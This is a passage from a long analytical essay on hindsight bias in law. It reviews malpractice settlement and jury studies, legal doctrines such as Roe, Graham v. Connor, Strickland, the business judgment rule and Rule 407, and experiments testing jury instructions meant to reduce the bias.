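In *Davis v. Lhim*, a Michigan case from 1983, a psychiatric patient shot and killed his mother when she tried to stop him from firing a shotgun. Her estate sued his psychiatrist. According to Peters, the only evidence of a threat to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier that he "keeps threatening his mother for money." The court decided that she was a foreseeable victim. Labine and Labine, who ran the experiment on therapists, suggest that hindsight may have influenced the decision. They may be right, but we can't know how the same judges would have interpreted the note if the mother had lived.

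Researchers have tried to get around this problem by studying many claims at once. Medical malpractice suits are useful because independent doctors can rate the care in each file, and researchers can compare those ratings with who got paid. If knowing the outcome strongly affects judgments in real cases, payment should depend heavily on the severity of the injury and only loosely on the quality of the care.

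### Does payment follow the quality of care?

In one small study, permanent disability predicted payment much better than negligence did. Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996), in *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation*, followed 51 claims over ten years and reported the results of 46. Plaintiffs received money in 10 of the 24 claims where reviewers found no injury from medical treatment, in 6 of the 13 where they found an injury but no negligence, and in 5 of the 9 where they found an injury caused by negligence. Seven of the eight permanently disabled plaintiffs received money, compared with 14 of the other 38. The researchers suggested that the process of deciding fault was "an expensive sideshow."

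Payment was 12 percentage points more common with negligence than without it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about −21 to +42 points, so the study was far too small to rule out a strong link.

Peters (2007), in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, finds other faults in the study. When the two reviewers disagreed about whether a doctor had been negligent, the researchers counted the claim as one without negligence, so some of the payments in that group may have gone to patients with a reasonable case. They also counted every payment as a win for the plaintiff, even if it consisted only of forgiving an unpaid bill. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, also thinks the finding is weakly supported and says that a large body of research on closed claims contradicts it.

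The largest study in that body of research, by Mark Taragin and colleagues, covered 8,231 claims against doctors insured by a company in New Jersey between 1977 and 1992. Peters's *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* describes how the company rated the care. If its claims representative had any doubt about whether a claim was defensible, a volunteer doctor from the same specialty reviewed it after talking to the representative, the defense lawyer and the doctor being sued.

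In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues drew 1,452 closed claims at random from five insurance companies. Trained doctors who did not work for the insurers spent an average of 1.6 hours reviewing each file. They decided whether treatment had injured the patient and, if so, whether a medical error had caused the injury. The table shows how often plaintiffs received payment in each study.

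| Study | Claims | Care rated good | Unclear | Care rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan, Sox and Burstin | 46 | 43% | – | 56% |
| Taragin and colleagues | 8,231 | 21% | 59% | 91% |
| Studdert and colleagues | 1,404 with injuries | 28% | – | 73% |

Taragin and colleagues concluded that whether a claim was defensible mattered more than how severe the injury was. But the insurer had good reason to settle claims that its own reviewer considered indefensible, so the 91% partly reflects how often it followed the reviewer's judgment. The 2006 study is better evidence because its reviewers had no such influence on payment.

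Those reviewers also rated their confidence that there had been an error on a six-point scale. The share of claims paid rose at every step, from 19% where there was little or no evidence of error to 84% where error was virtually certain. In the two middle groups, which the reviewers considered close calls, the shares were 52% and 61%. The gap between the ends of the scale is 65 points, but it narrows to the 45 points in the table when the close calls are sorted into "error" and "no error". Peters thinks a similar two-way split helped hide the link in the 1996 study.

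He also reviewed more than a dozen studies of settlements and found that all but the 1996 study linked payment to the strength of the claim. Patients received something in about 10% to 20% of weak cases, 40% to 65% of toss-ups and 85% to 90% of strong cases. The payments in weak cases were often token amounts.

Mistaken payment decisions in these records went against patients more often than doctors. Studdert and colleagues found that 16% of all claims involved a medical error but ended without payment, while 10% ended in payment although the reviewers saw no error.

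Newer data are plentiful but less useful for this question. *Impact of System and Diagnostic Errors on Medical Litigation Outcomes* (2022) found that in 1,399 Japanese malpractice suits, doctors lost more often where there had been a diagnostic or system error. This agrees with the American studies, but errors identified through a lawsuit don't provide an independent check on the court's decision. American payment reports now run to 2025 but include only paid claims. Without the unpaid claims and an independent rating of the care, a researcher can't tell whether severity or poor care led to the payment.

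### What juries decide

Only 15% of the claims in the 2006 study ended in a verdict, so most of the payments above reflect negotiations between lawyers and insurers. Peters's *Doctors & Juries* reviews three decades of research on cases that juries decided. According to his figures, as given in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*, plaintiffs won 10% to 20% of trials where reviewing doctors thought the evidence of negligence was weak, 20% to 30% where it was unclear, and 50% where it was strong.

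Juries were therefore easier on doctors than the reviewers were, even though doctors seem reluctant to condemn a colleague. Peters cites a study in which doctors read about treatment that a panel of senior physicians had judged clearly negligent. Only 30% said the patients should receive compensation.

These figures count against the idea that juries punish doctors for every bad result. They don't rule out an effect of hindsight, though, because all the jurors knew the outcome, whereas the experiments compared people who knew it with people who didn't. If jurors who hadn't heard about the injury would find against the doctor in 5% of weak cases, and hearing about it tripled that to 15%, doctors would still win 85% of those trials, which is within the range Peters found. Jurors may also be inclined to trust doctors, which could hide any bias from knowing about the injury.

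Claims that go to trial are also unrepresentative. In the 2006 study, 23% of claims without an error went to a verdict, compared with 10% of claims with one, presumably because insurers settle the cases they expect to lose. Plaintiffs won 9% of the verdicts in claims without an error and 43% in claims with one. Some of the claims with errors that reached a jury may have had weaknesses that the insurer's lawyers noticed but the reviewers missed.

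### How claims reach a court

Court records contain almost no cases like the no-flood versions in the experiments. In the 2006 study, only 37 of the 1,452 claims involved no injury. Six of those plaintiffs received payment, but that low number is weak evidence of how anyone judged the care, because a negligence claim also requires damage.

Few injured patients sue. In New York, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) found one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. They caution that even this ratio overstates how many negligently injured patients sued, because most of the claims in their sample came from patients whose injuries the researchers did not attribute to negligence.

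Patients with a negligent injury are more than 20 times as likely to make a claim as other patients, but there are so few of them that most claims can still involve no negligence. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* compares malpractice claims to a screening test for a rare disease, which can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients suffer negligent injuries and 2% of those sue, which makes 20 claims. If the other 99,000 sue at one twentieth of that rate, they bring 99 claims, so about five in six claims involve no negligence.

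Money affects which patients sue. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of what the patient recovers, which Studdert and colleagues put at 35%. At that rate, a 60% chance of winning $50,000 is worth $10,500 to the lawyer before paying any experts, while a 10% chance of winning $1 million is worth $35,000. The lawyer might well refuse the stronger claim and take the weaker one. Accordingly, 80% of claims in the 2006 study involved death or a significant or major disability. Severe harm is also common in recent payments. In *Product and Equipment Coding in National Practitioner Data Bank Malpractice Payment Reports*, which covers 2019 to 2025, severe injury or death accounted for 45.7% of 42,610 reports that involved one practitioner and no coded product or equipment.

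If lawyers choose this way, severe claims will on average rest on weaker evidence than minor ones, and a court that ignored severity would reject a larger share of them. So if severe and minor claims succeeded equally often, the court would have been more generous to severely injured plaintiffs than their evidence deserved, even though severity would appear to have made no difference.

Studdert and colleagues found no sign that the claims without errors involved more serious injuries. The patient had died in 27% of the claims with an error and 26% of those without one. This is somewhat reassuring, provided that injury severity didn't affect the reviewers' ratings.

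Some kinds of error are also easier to sue over. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (2026) points out that claims over objects left inside a patient are attractive because fault is often obvious from the medical record. These claims probably make up a larger share of payments than of preventable harm. They also make the courts look good at detecting negligence, because almost anyone would judge them correctly.

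### What a settlement measures

Most malpractice claims end without a finding about the doctor's care. In *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021) found that 65.9% of 6,779 claims were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed, and another 22.8% were settled. The remaining claims, about one in nine, went to trial or ended in some other way.

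In a settlement, each side multiplies the likely damages by the patient's chance of winning. An insurer that puts that chance at 20% would expect to lose $4,000 on a $20,000 claim and $200,000 on a $1 million claim. It may well pay something to avoid the larger risk, even if its lawyers think equally well of both doctors. This could explain why seven of the eight permanently disabled plaintiffs in the 1996 study received money, even if no one misjudged their care. Hindsight could still affect the 20% estimate, since the lawyers know about the injury and may expect a jury to react to it, but the payment alone can't show how they reached that estimate.

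### Reviewers who knew how the patient fared

All of these comparisons treat the reviewers' ratings as correct. In the 2006 study, the reviewers could see what had happened to the patient and whether the insurer had paid. The researchers had no practical way to remove the payment information from the files, so they told reviewers to ignore it. Studdert and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about a payment may have made reviewers more likely to find an error, and that knowing there was none may have made them less likely to find one. Either effect would make payment seem to match the quality of care more closely than it does.

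The reviewers' knowledge of the injury is the more serious problem for detecting hindsight. Suppose every doctor in 100 claims took the same reasonable care, and 50 of the patients died. If the reviewers and the jury both fault the doctors whose patients died and clear the rest, they agree in all 100 cases. A researcher who treats the reviewers' judgments as correct would conclude that the jury was always right, even though it was wrong about 50 doctors.

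Outcome bias may well have affected the reviewers' ratings. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (1991), Brennan, Leape and colleagues had reviewers examine 30,121 hospital records. The share of injuries the reviewers attributed to negligence rose with the severity of the injury. Negligent treatment may simply do more damage, but the anesthesiologists in the experiment by Caplan and colleagues also rated care more harshly when the injury was permanent, even though the care was identical.

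Even without bias, the ratings are imprecise. When a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files in the 2006 study, agreement about error was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For missed or delayed diagnoses, it was 0.42. Peters notes that experts who judge someone else's past work typically disagree in a quarter or more of cases, so a court that disagrees with a reviewer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

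A better study would hide the injury from the reviewers. This is hard with a thick hospital file but easier in radiology, as shown by the blind mammogram readings Brady lists. Researchers could mix scans from lawsuits with ordinary ones, have radiologists read them all blind, and compare the readings with the payments.

### A cleaner test from football

Blind review would give researchers a fairer measure of the care, but they would still have almost no cases in which the patient escaped harm. To isolate the effect of the outcome, they need cases where chance decided whether it was good or bad, and where someone judged the conduct either way.

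In *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (2019), the economists Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page studied football (soccer) shots that hit a goalpost. Whether such a shot bounces in or out depends on a difference too small for any player to control. Gauriot and Page compared scoring and non-scoring shots from similar places on the field, so the players had on average done about equally well. Evaluators still gave better ratings to players whose shots had gone in, and the lucky goals also influenced managers' decisions.

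The football evaluators were not making a legal judgment about whether a player had taken reasonable care, and nobody had told them to disregard the result. A goal also has value to the team, so a rating of a player's contribution to the match can properly include it. Counting the goal is harder to justify when a manager is deciding about a player's future, because a lucky bounce is almost no evidence of how he will play next week.

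The study is still a useful model because the unlucky shots stay in the data and the comparison doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of how good each shot was. A medical version might start with two nurses who give the wrong drug in the same way, one to a patient who is allergic to it and one to a patient who isn't. A hospital committee that reviews near misses as well as injuries could judge both nurses, while a court would normally hear only about the nurse whose patient was allergic.

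## Legal rules meant to limit hindsight

Courts worried about hindsight long before psychologists measured it, and several legal rules try to limit its influence. Rachlinski (1998), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, argues that these rules show that the law has adapted to the bias. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, compares this adaptation to engineering. Civil engineers can't calculate exactly how much support a building needs, so they multiply their estimate by a safety factor of between three and eight, which keeps the building standing even though the estimate is no more accurate.

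He thinks judges face a similar problem, because no method suitable for a courtroom gets people to judge a past risk as they would have judged it beforehand. Courts therefore work around the bias by excluding evidence that didn't exist at the time, or by judging the defendant against a standard that already existed. Some rules also specify whose viewpoint the court should take, or require it to examine how a decision was made instead of how it turned out. Most of these rules help defendants, so they also leave some people injured by carelessness without compensation.

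### Taking the defendant's viewpoint

The best-known English authority is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley had minor operations on the same day at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both were left paralyzed from the waist down. The hospital kept its spinal anesthetic in glass ampoules stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The Court of Appeal accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until a textbook warned of it in 1951. Lord Justice Denning wrote that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The two men received no compensation because the hospital had not been careless given what was known in 1947, though storing ampoules this way would have been careless by 1954.

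The court in *Roe* had an unusually easy task because it could date the discovery of the danger. In the drawbridge experiment, everyone knew before the accident that the river might flood. The dispute was about how likely a flood was, and the students could not use a textbook to establish when a 10% risk had become apparent.

American courts use a similar rule for police officers. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop for orange juice. He saw a long line and hurried out, which made an officer suspicious enough to stop the car he was riding in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, who suffered a broken foot and other injuries before the first officer learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and not with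 "the 20/20 vision of hindsight." Officers therefore aren't liable merely because the person they hurt turned out to be harmless. However, courts do consider what the officers in this case had already heard about Graham's illness.

Some federal appeals courts made the rule much narrower by looking only at the moment when the officer faced a threat. The law firm Weil, which filed a brief against this test, says in *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit’s “Moment of the Threat” Doctrine* that it prevailed in four of them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about a traffic stop near Houston. An officer, Roberto Felix, had pulled over Ashtian Barnes for unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts ruled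 for Felix because they considered only those two seconds, when he was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life.

The justices unanimously held that a court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including what happened earlier in the encounter. This is consistent with *Graham*, because Felix knew about the tolls, the conversation and his own jump when he fired. A rule against hindsight should exclude only what an officer learns later. Earlier events can help either side. In a 2014 case, the Court found a shooting justified partly because the driver had just led police on a five-minute chase at speeds sometimes over 100 miles an hour.

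The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Barnes's mother should win or whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. Four justices added that when a driver pulls away, an officer can let him go, chase him, shoot at the tires or try to stop the car, and any of these might get someone killed. They reminded judges not to expect an officer at the roadside to be as calm as a judge in chambers.

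Criminal defense lawyers have stronger protection. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a man sentenced to death after pleading guilty to three murders complained that his lawyer had not sought character witnesses or a psychiatric examination. The Supreme Court held that a prisoner must show both that the lawyer's work was unreasonable and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the mistakes. Because hindsight makes a failed defense look worse, a court must apply a "strong presumption" that the lawyer acted reasonably. In a blog post titled *Hindsight Bias*, a lawyer asks why doctors and manufacturers don't get the same presumption. Doctors do get something similar where courts judge them by medical custom.

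Hindsight may also affect the prisoner's second task, which is to show that his lawyer's errors mattered to the outcome. A judge who knows that the defense failed may see the failure as inevitable and conclude that a better lawyer would have made no difference. Hindsight bias would then hurt the prisoner in two ways, because he must also overcome a presumption meant to protect his lawyer from that bias.

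Rachlinski's reading of the psychology suggests that viewpoint rules are the weakest kind, because instructions like those in the drawbridge experiment do little to reduce the bias. The presumption in *Strickland* does more because it can change the result even when hindsight distorts the judge's view of the lawyer. But it protects careless lawyers as much as careful ones.

### Examining how the decision was made

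Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that company directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless shareholders overcome that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was a good one. Two cases from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, show how far the rule separates directors' liability from the results of their decisions.

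In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom. They hadn't read the merger agreement and had no study of what the company was worth. The price was $55 a share for stock that had been trading below $40. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves before deciding.

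Shareholders sued Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, citing public warnings about the housing market that the directors had allegedly ignored. In 2009, Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the claims about mortgage risk and wrote that a court can hardly tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a risk properly. He allowed only a claim about a departing chief executive's pay package to go ahead.

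The courts ruled against the directors who had obtained a high price and for the directors whose bank had lost billions. A rule about process should sometimes produce such outcomes, which would make no sense if courts judged directors by results. The rulings also show that such a rule doesn't always favor defendants.

The rule doesn't remove hindsight completely, because a court still has to decide afterward how much preparation was enough. A warning about the housing market looks more important after a crash, and so does the failure to ask for a report. Directors can also protect themselves by commissioning studies they don't need. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies free their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, so shareholders who can prove a careless process may still recover nothing from them.

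Peters notes that Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered a similar good-faith standard for doctors but decided against it. One difference is that shareholders can survive one bad decision by spreading their money over many companies, while a patient can't spread the risk of an operation that way.

### Using standards that existed before the accident

Courts instead often judge doctors by professional custom. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and specialists disagreed about whether patients should have one. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury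 found for the hospital.

Under this rule, the court asks whether a responsible group of doctors omitted relaxants in 1954, and the answer doesn't depend on the injury. But a patient may lose because the profession has tolerated a poor practice. The House of Lords later reduced that risk in *Bolitho* (1997) by letting courts reject a medical practice that has no logical basis. The judge who decides whether a practice was logical will usually know how the patient fared, so hindsight can influence that decision.

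American courts in most fields treat custom as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. Learned Hand gave the classic reason in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), in which two tugs missed storm warnings because they had no working radios, and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Medicine has been the main exception. Peters cites a 1985 Mississippi decision that explicitly defended deference to medical custom as a way to avoid judging in hindsight, but he also found that courts were slowly abandoning that deference.

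Rachlinski would like courts to rely on custom more often, but he accepts that it is a poor guide when the people at risk don't know about the risk or can't easily bargain with those who create it. Suppose that a $30 cover would keep the warehouse drain clear and prevent the 1% chance of a $5,000 flood next door, but that no warehouse owner in town buys one. Leaving the cover off is negligent under the Hand formula, because the cover costs less than the $50 of expected damage it would prevent. If custom decided the case, the owner would win and the shopkeeper next door would bear the loss. The shopkeeper isn't a customer of the warehouse, so its owner has no commercial reason to consider his losses.

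Safety regulations can also provide a standard. A defendant who obeyed them can usually offer this as evidence of care, though a jury may still decide that a reasonable person would have done more. Sometimes compliance ends the case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst inside a patient, and the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked his state-law claims. The Court reasoned that regulators weigh a device's benefits against its risks, while a jury sees only the patient the device injured. That is a good reason to trust a regulator's judgment over a jury's if the regulator had good information, but if it didn't, patients lose their claims because of someone else's mistake.

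"State of the art" rules protect manufacturers from liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered when they sold the product. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held that asbestos companies could be liable for not warning of a danger even if it had been unknowable. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), about an antibiotic that discolored a child's teeth, the court largely retreated from that position and judged the manufacturer by the knowledge available at the time. But the manufacturer had to prove that the knowledge wasn't available, which is fairer to the child's family than making them prove what a drug company could have known.

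Hindsight is also a problem in patent law, because an inventor can't patent something obvious and most inventions look more obvious once somebody has explained them. Rachlinski points out that courts therefore consider whether an invention met a need that people had long failed to satisfy, and whether it was an immediate commercial success. If the invention was both obvious and valuable, someone should have made it sooner. Sales come after the invention, so courts are using later evidence to correct for hindsight. This evidence is useful because a judge can assess it without having to imagine not knowing the solution.

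### Keeping later repairs out of the trial

After an accident, people often fix whatever caused it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using such a repair to prove negligence, a product defect, or the need for a warning. They may use it for other purposes, such as showing who controlled the property or, if the defendant disputes it, that the precaution was feasible.

A repair is often a sensible response to new information. The city with short flood records, for example, had good reason to start paying for its precaution only after the flood, but a jury that hears about the new spending may take it as an admission that the city should have paid the year before. The official notes to the rule quote a Victorian judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before."

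The rule's other purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) cites *Flaminio v. Honda*, a 1984 motorcycle case in which a federal appeals court explained that this purpose assumes jurors would give a repair too much weight. If jurors gave it only the weight it deserved, defendants would have little reason to put repairs off. The rule therefore makes most sense if jurors do overreact to repairs.

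The rule deprives injured people of some relevant evidence. A cheap repair made the morning after an accident may be the clearest sign that the defendant already knew about the problem. Rachlinski thinks the loss is slight, but concedes that the rule could be an overreaction if hindsight has only a small effect. The rule also can't protect a defendant whose case a judge decides alone, since the judge may have to hear about the repair to exclude it and may still be influenced by it, as judges were by the recall letter in the gasoline-can experiment.

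### Trustees and the limits of Rachlinski's thesis

Rachlinski doesn't think courts have adapted everywhere, and his main counterexample is the law on trustees, who invest money for someone else. Eighteenth-century English courts published a short list of approved investments, at first only government bonds. Trustees who kept to the list weren't liable for losses, but those who bought anything else had to make up any loss, however sensible the purchase had been. Trustees therefore tended to choose safe investments with low returns, which protected the trustees more than it helped the families whose money they managed.

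The list was itself a standard fixed beforehand, so having one isn't enough. The standard's content also matters, as does what happens to people who reasonably depart from it.

Rachlinski attributes the contrast to who decides the cases. Judges find it easier to see a bias in other people than in themselves, so they are more likely to guard against it in cases that usually go to juries. Judges normally decide trust disputes themselves, and they may not have noticed that they needed protection from their own hindsight.

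This explanation is plausible for Rule 407 but hard to apply to the business judgment rule. Delaware's Court of Chancery has no juries, yet its judges have developed some of the strongest protection against hindsight in American law. *Strickland* also restrains judges, who decide most complaints about defense lawyers. Sympathy for fellow professionals might explain both rules at least as well, since judges have reason to understand lawyers' work and perhaps directors' work too.

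A rule that would reduce hindsight bias may exist for some other reason. Courts might defer to doctors because they respect medical expertise, or to directors because they want companies to take risks. Supporting Rachlinski's thesis therefore requires looking at when judges use a rule, as well as showing that it could reduce hindsight bias.

### Testing the rule against "fraud by hindsight"

Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort studied lawsuits by investors. In a typical case, a company makes an optimistic forecast, bad news follows and the share price falls. Investors then claim that the managers knew about the trouble and hid it. Judges often dismiss such complaints as "fraud by hindsight", a phrase Judge Henry Friendly coined in *Denny v. Barber* (1978).

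Friendly's own case involved little danger of hindsight bias. A bank's loans had gone bad after a rise in oil prices and a financial crisis in New York City, neither of which the bank could have foreseen better than anyone else. People seem to show less bias when an outside accident causes the outcome. In an experiment that Gulati and colleagues cite, people who read that a freak snowstorm had decided a war did not exaggerate how well they could have predicted the result.

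The phrase became popular only after Judge Frank Easterbrook used it more broadly in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), declaring that there is no fraud by hindsight. Friendly had found only that the later bad news was insufficient in one case. The number of published opinions using the phrase rose from about two a year to about 27. Investor class actions roughly tripled over the period, which explains only part of the increase.

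The researchers found the phrase in 320 of 1,097 opinions in such cases from 1991 to 2002. They worked out how judges trying to correct the bias would act and compared this with what judges did.

| | If judges were correcting the bias | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | Mostly after both sides had gathered evidence | Over 90% at the start, on the complaint alone |
| Issue | Mostly whether a warning sign was important enough to disclose | Over 98% about the managers' state of mind |
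| Method | Comparison with an outside standard set beforehand | A warning about hindsight, then the judge's own impression |
| Hindsight that helps defendants | Judges guard against it too | Judges guard only against hindsight that helps investors |
| Development | More precise over time | Broader, but no more precise |

The stage matters because a judge who has only the complaint can fairly treat the bad outcome as some evidence, as can someone who knows only that a driver had an accident. Once the judge can read the managers' internal reports, the failed forecast should add much less and is more likely to mislead. Judges were therefore applying the rule at the complaint stage, when it was least needed.

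Hindsight can also help defendants. Suppose a company that depends heavily on its chief executive predicts ten years of growth, but states deep in its prospectus that it can't guarantee her health. After she has a heart attack, that statement looks like a serious warning, and a court may decide that no reasonable investor could have relied on the forecast. Before the heart attack, most investors would sensibly have ignored the statement. Gulati and colleagues found that judges didn't guard against this version of the bias.

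They conclude that judges use the rule to clear weak or troublesome cases from their dockets rather than to correct hindsight bias. Defendants won 70% of the rulings that used the phrase and 47% of those that didn't. But this gap doesn't prove that the rule caused the dismissals, because a judge who has already decided to dismiss a case may add the phrase as a justification.

The timing is better evidence, although judges have few chances to use any rule after the first stage because most investor suits that survive it settle. To allow for this, the researchers compared opinions with and without the phrase over six years. Only 3% of those with the phrase came at the later stage of summary judgment, compared with 12% of those without it. The figure for state of mind depends more on interpretation. When the researchers sorted the opinions by the section in which the phrase appeared, about 60%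 concerned state of mind and 35% the importance of the information. The state-of-mind figure rose above 98% only after they reread the passages and reclassified them. They also acknowledge that few experiments have tested how hindsight affects judgments of what someone actually knew.

The study therefore shows more about how judges use the rule than about their motives. A judge could sincerely fear hindsight and still apply the rule at the wrong time. Whatever the judge's motive, investors lose before they can see the documents that might prove fraud. Rachlinski had warned in 2000 that hindsight could become a convenient excuse for dismissing unpopular plaintiffs, and named investors as an example.

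### Peters's case against wider reform

Some scholars want the law to go further. Rachlinski calls for more reliance on custom, and Peters lists other proposals to replace lawsuits with safety regulation and to make plaintiffs prove negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Peters argued in 1999 that such reforms were premature because nobody knew how strong the bias was in real trials and the changes would all favor defendants.

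Rachlinski agrees about the burden of proof, saying that a higher standard addresses the effects of hindsight bias rather than the bias itself. Suppose that hindsight adds ten percentage points to a jury's belief that the defendant was careless, and that "clear and convincing" means 75%. A jury that should have put the probability of carelessness at 45% will put it at 55%, and the higher standard prevents a mistaken verdict. But a jury that should have put it at 60% will put it at 70%, and the higher standard defeats a plaintiff who deserved to win.

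Peters also argues that other biases already help defendants. Jurors who begin with doubts about plaintiffs tend to keep those doubts. People also underestimate how often a complicated system fails when any one of many parts can go wrong, which may make a surgeon's or a highway designer's choices look safer than they were. In one study he cites, anesthesiologists reviewed twelve cases based on real trials and strongly disagreed with the jury in five. In four of those, the jury had cleared a doctor whose care the reviewers thought inappropriate.

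Peters argues that hindsight bias may partly offset the rarity of lawsuits, and his evidence includes a RAND study in which 81% of people with disabling injuries took no action. But the bias helps only victims who sue, so the two errors can't cancel out for any particular victim.

Peters's argument is more persuasive as a reason to test reforms in a sensible order. Deference to custom would deprive some injured people of a valid claim even if jurors were only slightly biased. He would first try changes that don't depend on giving one side a legal advantage, such as clearer jury instructions and separate trials on fault and damages.

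## Tests of courtroom procedures against hindsight

Experiments give little support to jury instructions that only warn about hindsight. People do better when a procedure makes them work out how things could have gone differently. Hiding the outcome would deal with the problem most directly, but it is hard to do in a lawsuit.

### Warnings and instructions

A warning is the easiest remedy to give, since a judge can read one aloud in a minute. It should work if people count the outcome only because they don't know they shouldn't, or because they aren't trying hard enough. Gordon (2014) reviews the research on remedies in a master's thesis, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, and finds little evidence for either explanation. Researchers have offered people money for accurate answers, urged them to try harder and told them they would have to account for their performance, but none of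 this reduced the bias. Detailed explanations of the bias didn't help, and neither did feedback followed by another attempt. The accountability result comes from a single study, but it counts against Peters's suggestion that real jurors may do better because they have to defend their verdicts.

Gordon compares the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see after learning it is an illusion. Someone who knows about a flood has already connected the ice, the barge and the bridge into a story that ends in the flood, and an instruction to ignore the flood does not undo those connections.

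Jury instructions against hindsight have a similar record. Conklin quotes several and adds one of his own. In 2002, Clarkson, Emby and Watt tested two of the quoted instructions on mock jurors in a case against an auditor.

| Case | What the instruction said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge | Hindsight is always 20/20, so think of every way the event might have gone differently | No reduction |
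| Auditor, short version | Jurors have shown hindsight bias when judging auditors | No reduction |
| Auditor, long version | The same, plus examples of what the auditor couldn't have known and a statement that using them is unfair | Reduced the bias |
| Patent | Don't consider the inventor's solution when deciding whether it was obvious | No reduction |
| Prank or political rally | Before hearing the facts: people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, so try to view the facts as someone who doesn't know the outcome | Lower estimates of risk |

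The longer auditor instruction may have worked because it listed specific things to set aside, such as a recession that got worse after the audit. It may also have made jurors more lenient by calling the use of such facts unfair. Clarkson and his colleagues also removed the outcome's effect by telling jurors what a finding of negligence would do to the auditor's career and finances. Gordon calls this "rebiasing", because sympathy for the auditor offsets the effect of the outcome without necessarily correcting jurors' view of the risk. A judge could hardly give such an instruction and remain neutral. The plaintiff's lawyer could also appeal to sympathy, probably more successfully if the plaintiff were badly hurt.

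The patent instruction comes from *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006), which found that hindsight distorted decisions about whether an invention was obvious more than it distorts other legal judgments, and that explicit warnings didn't help. The experiments concerned inventions rather than conduct, so an instruction that fails in a patent case might do better in a negligence case. A juror who knows about a flood can at least imagine a winter without one, but someone who has seen how a device works may find it very hard to imagine being unable to work it out.

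Conklin thinks earlier instructions failed because jurors heard them after learning the outcome. In 2021, he gave each of 132 people recruited online one of two short cases. In one, a student in a mask jumps out at his roommate with a fake gun as a joke, and the roommate's grandfather has a heart attack. In the other, supporters who attended a heated political rally kill two congressmen the next day. Half the participants read his warning about hindsight bias before the case. On average, those who read it put the likelihood that the defendant's behavior would lead to injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% among the others. The difference was significant overall and in the prank case but fell short of the usual 5% standard in the rally case (p = 0.073).

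Nobody in this experiment judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so it's unclear what an unbiased estimate would have been. The warning removed less than a third of the bias if people who hadn't heard about the injuries would have said 10%, but it overcorrected if they would have said 50%. The warning also told participants that such estimates tend to be too high, so some may simply have lowered theirs. The experiment didn't test whether the timing mattered, because nobody read the warning after the facts. The drawbridge jurors heard an appeal to consider other possibilities both at the start of the trial and near the end, and it made almost no difference. A court could easily use Conklin's warning, but the case for it is much weaker than he suggests.

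### Writing out reasons for other outcomes

Asking people to write down how things could have turned out differently reduces hindsight bias more than asking them to think about it. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing which was correct. Others read that a particular one was correct and estimated what they would have said without knowing. Some participants in both groups also wrote one reason why each diagnosis might be correct, and hindsight bias was less common among them.

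A neuropsychologist who has to write a reason supporting a rejected diagnosis must search the case history for a symptom that fits it. This reminds the neuropsychologist of facts that are easy to neglect once the answer is known. Arkes and his colleagues titled their paper "Eliminating the Hindsight Bias", but Gordon concludes that the technique works only if people produce a list of alternatives, and that even then it reduces the bias without eliminating it.

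In an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, listing a few ways events could have turned out differently reduced people's hindsight bias, but having to list many increased it. Those asked for many probably struggled to think of them and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was almost inevitable.

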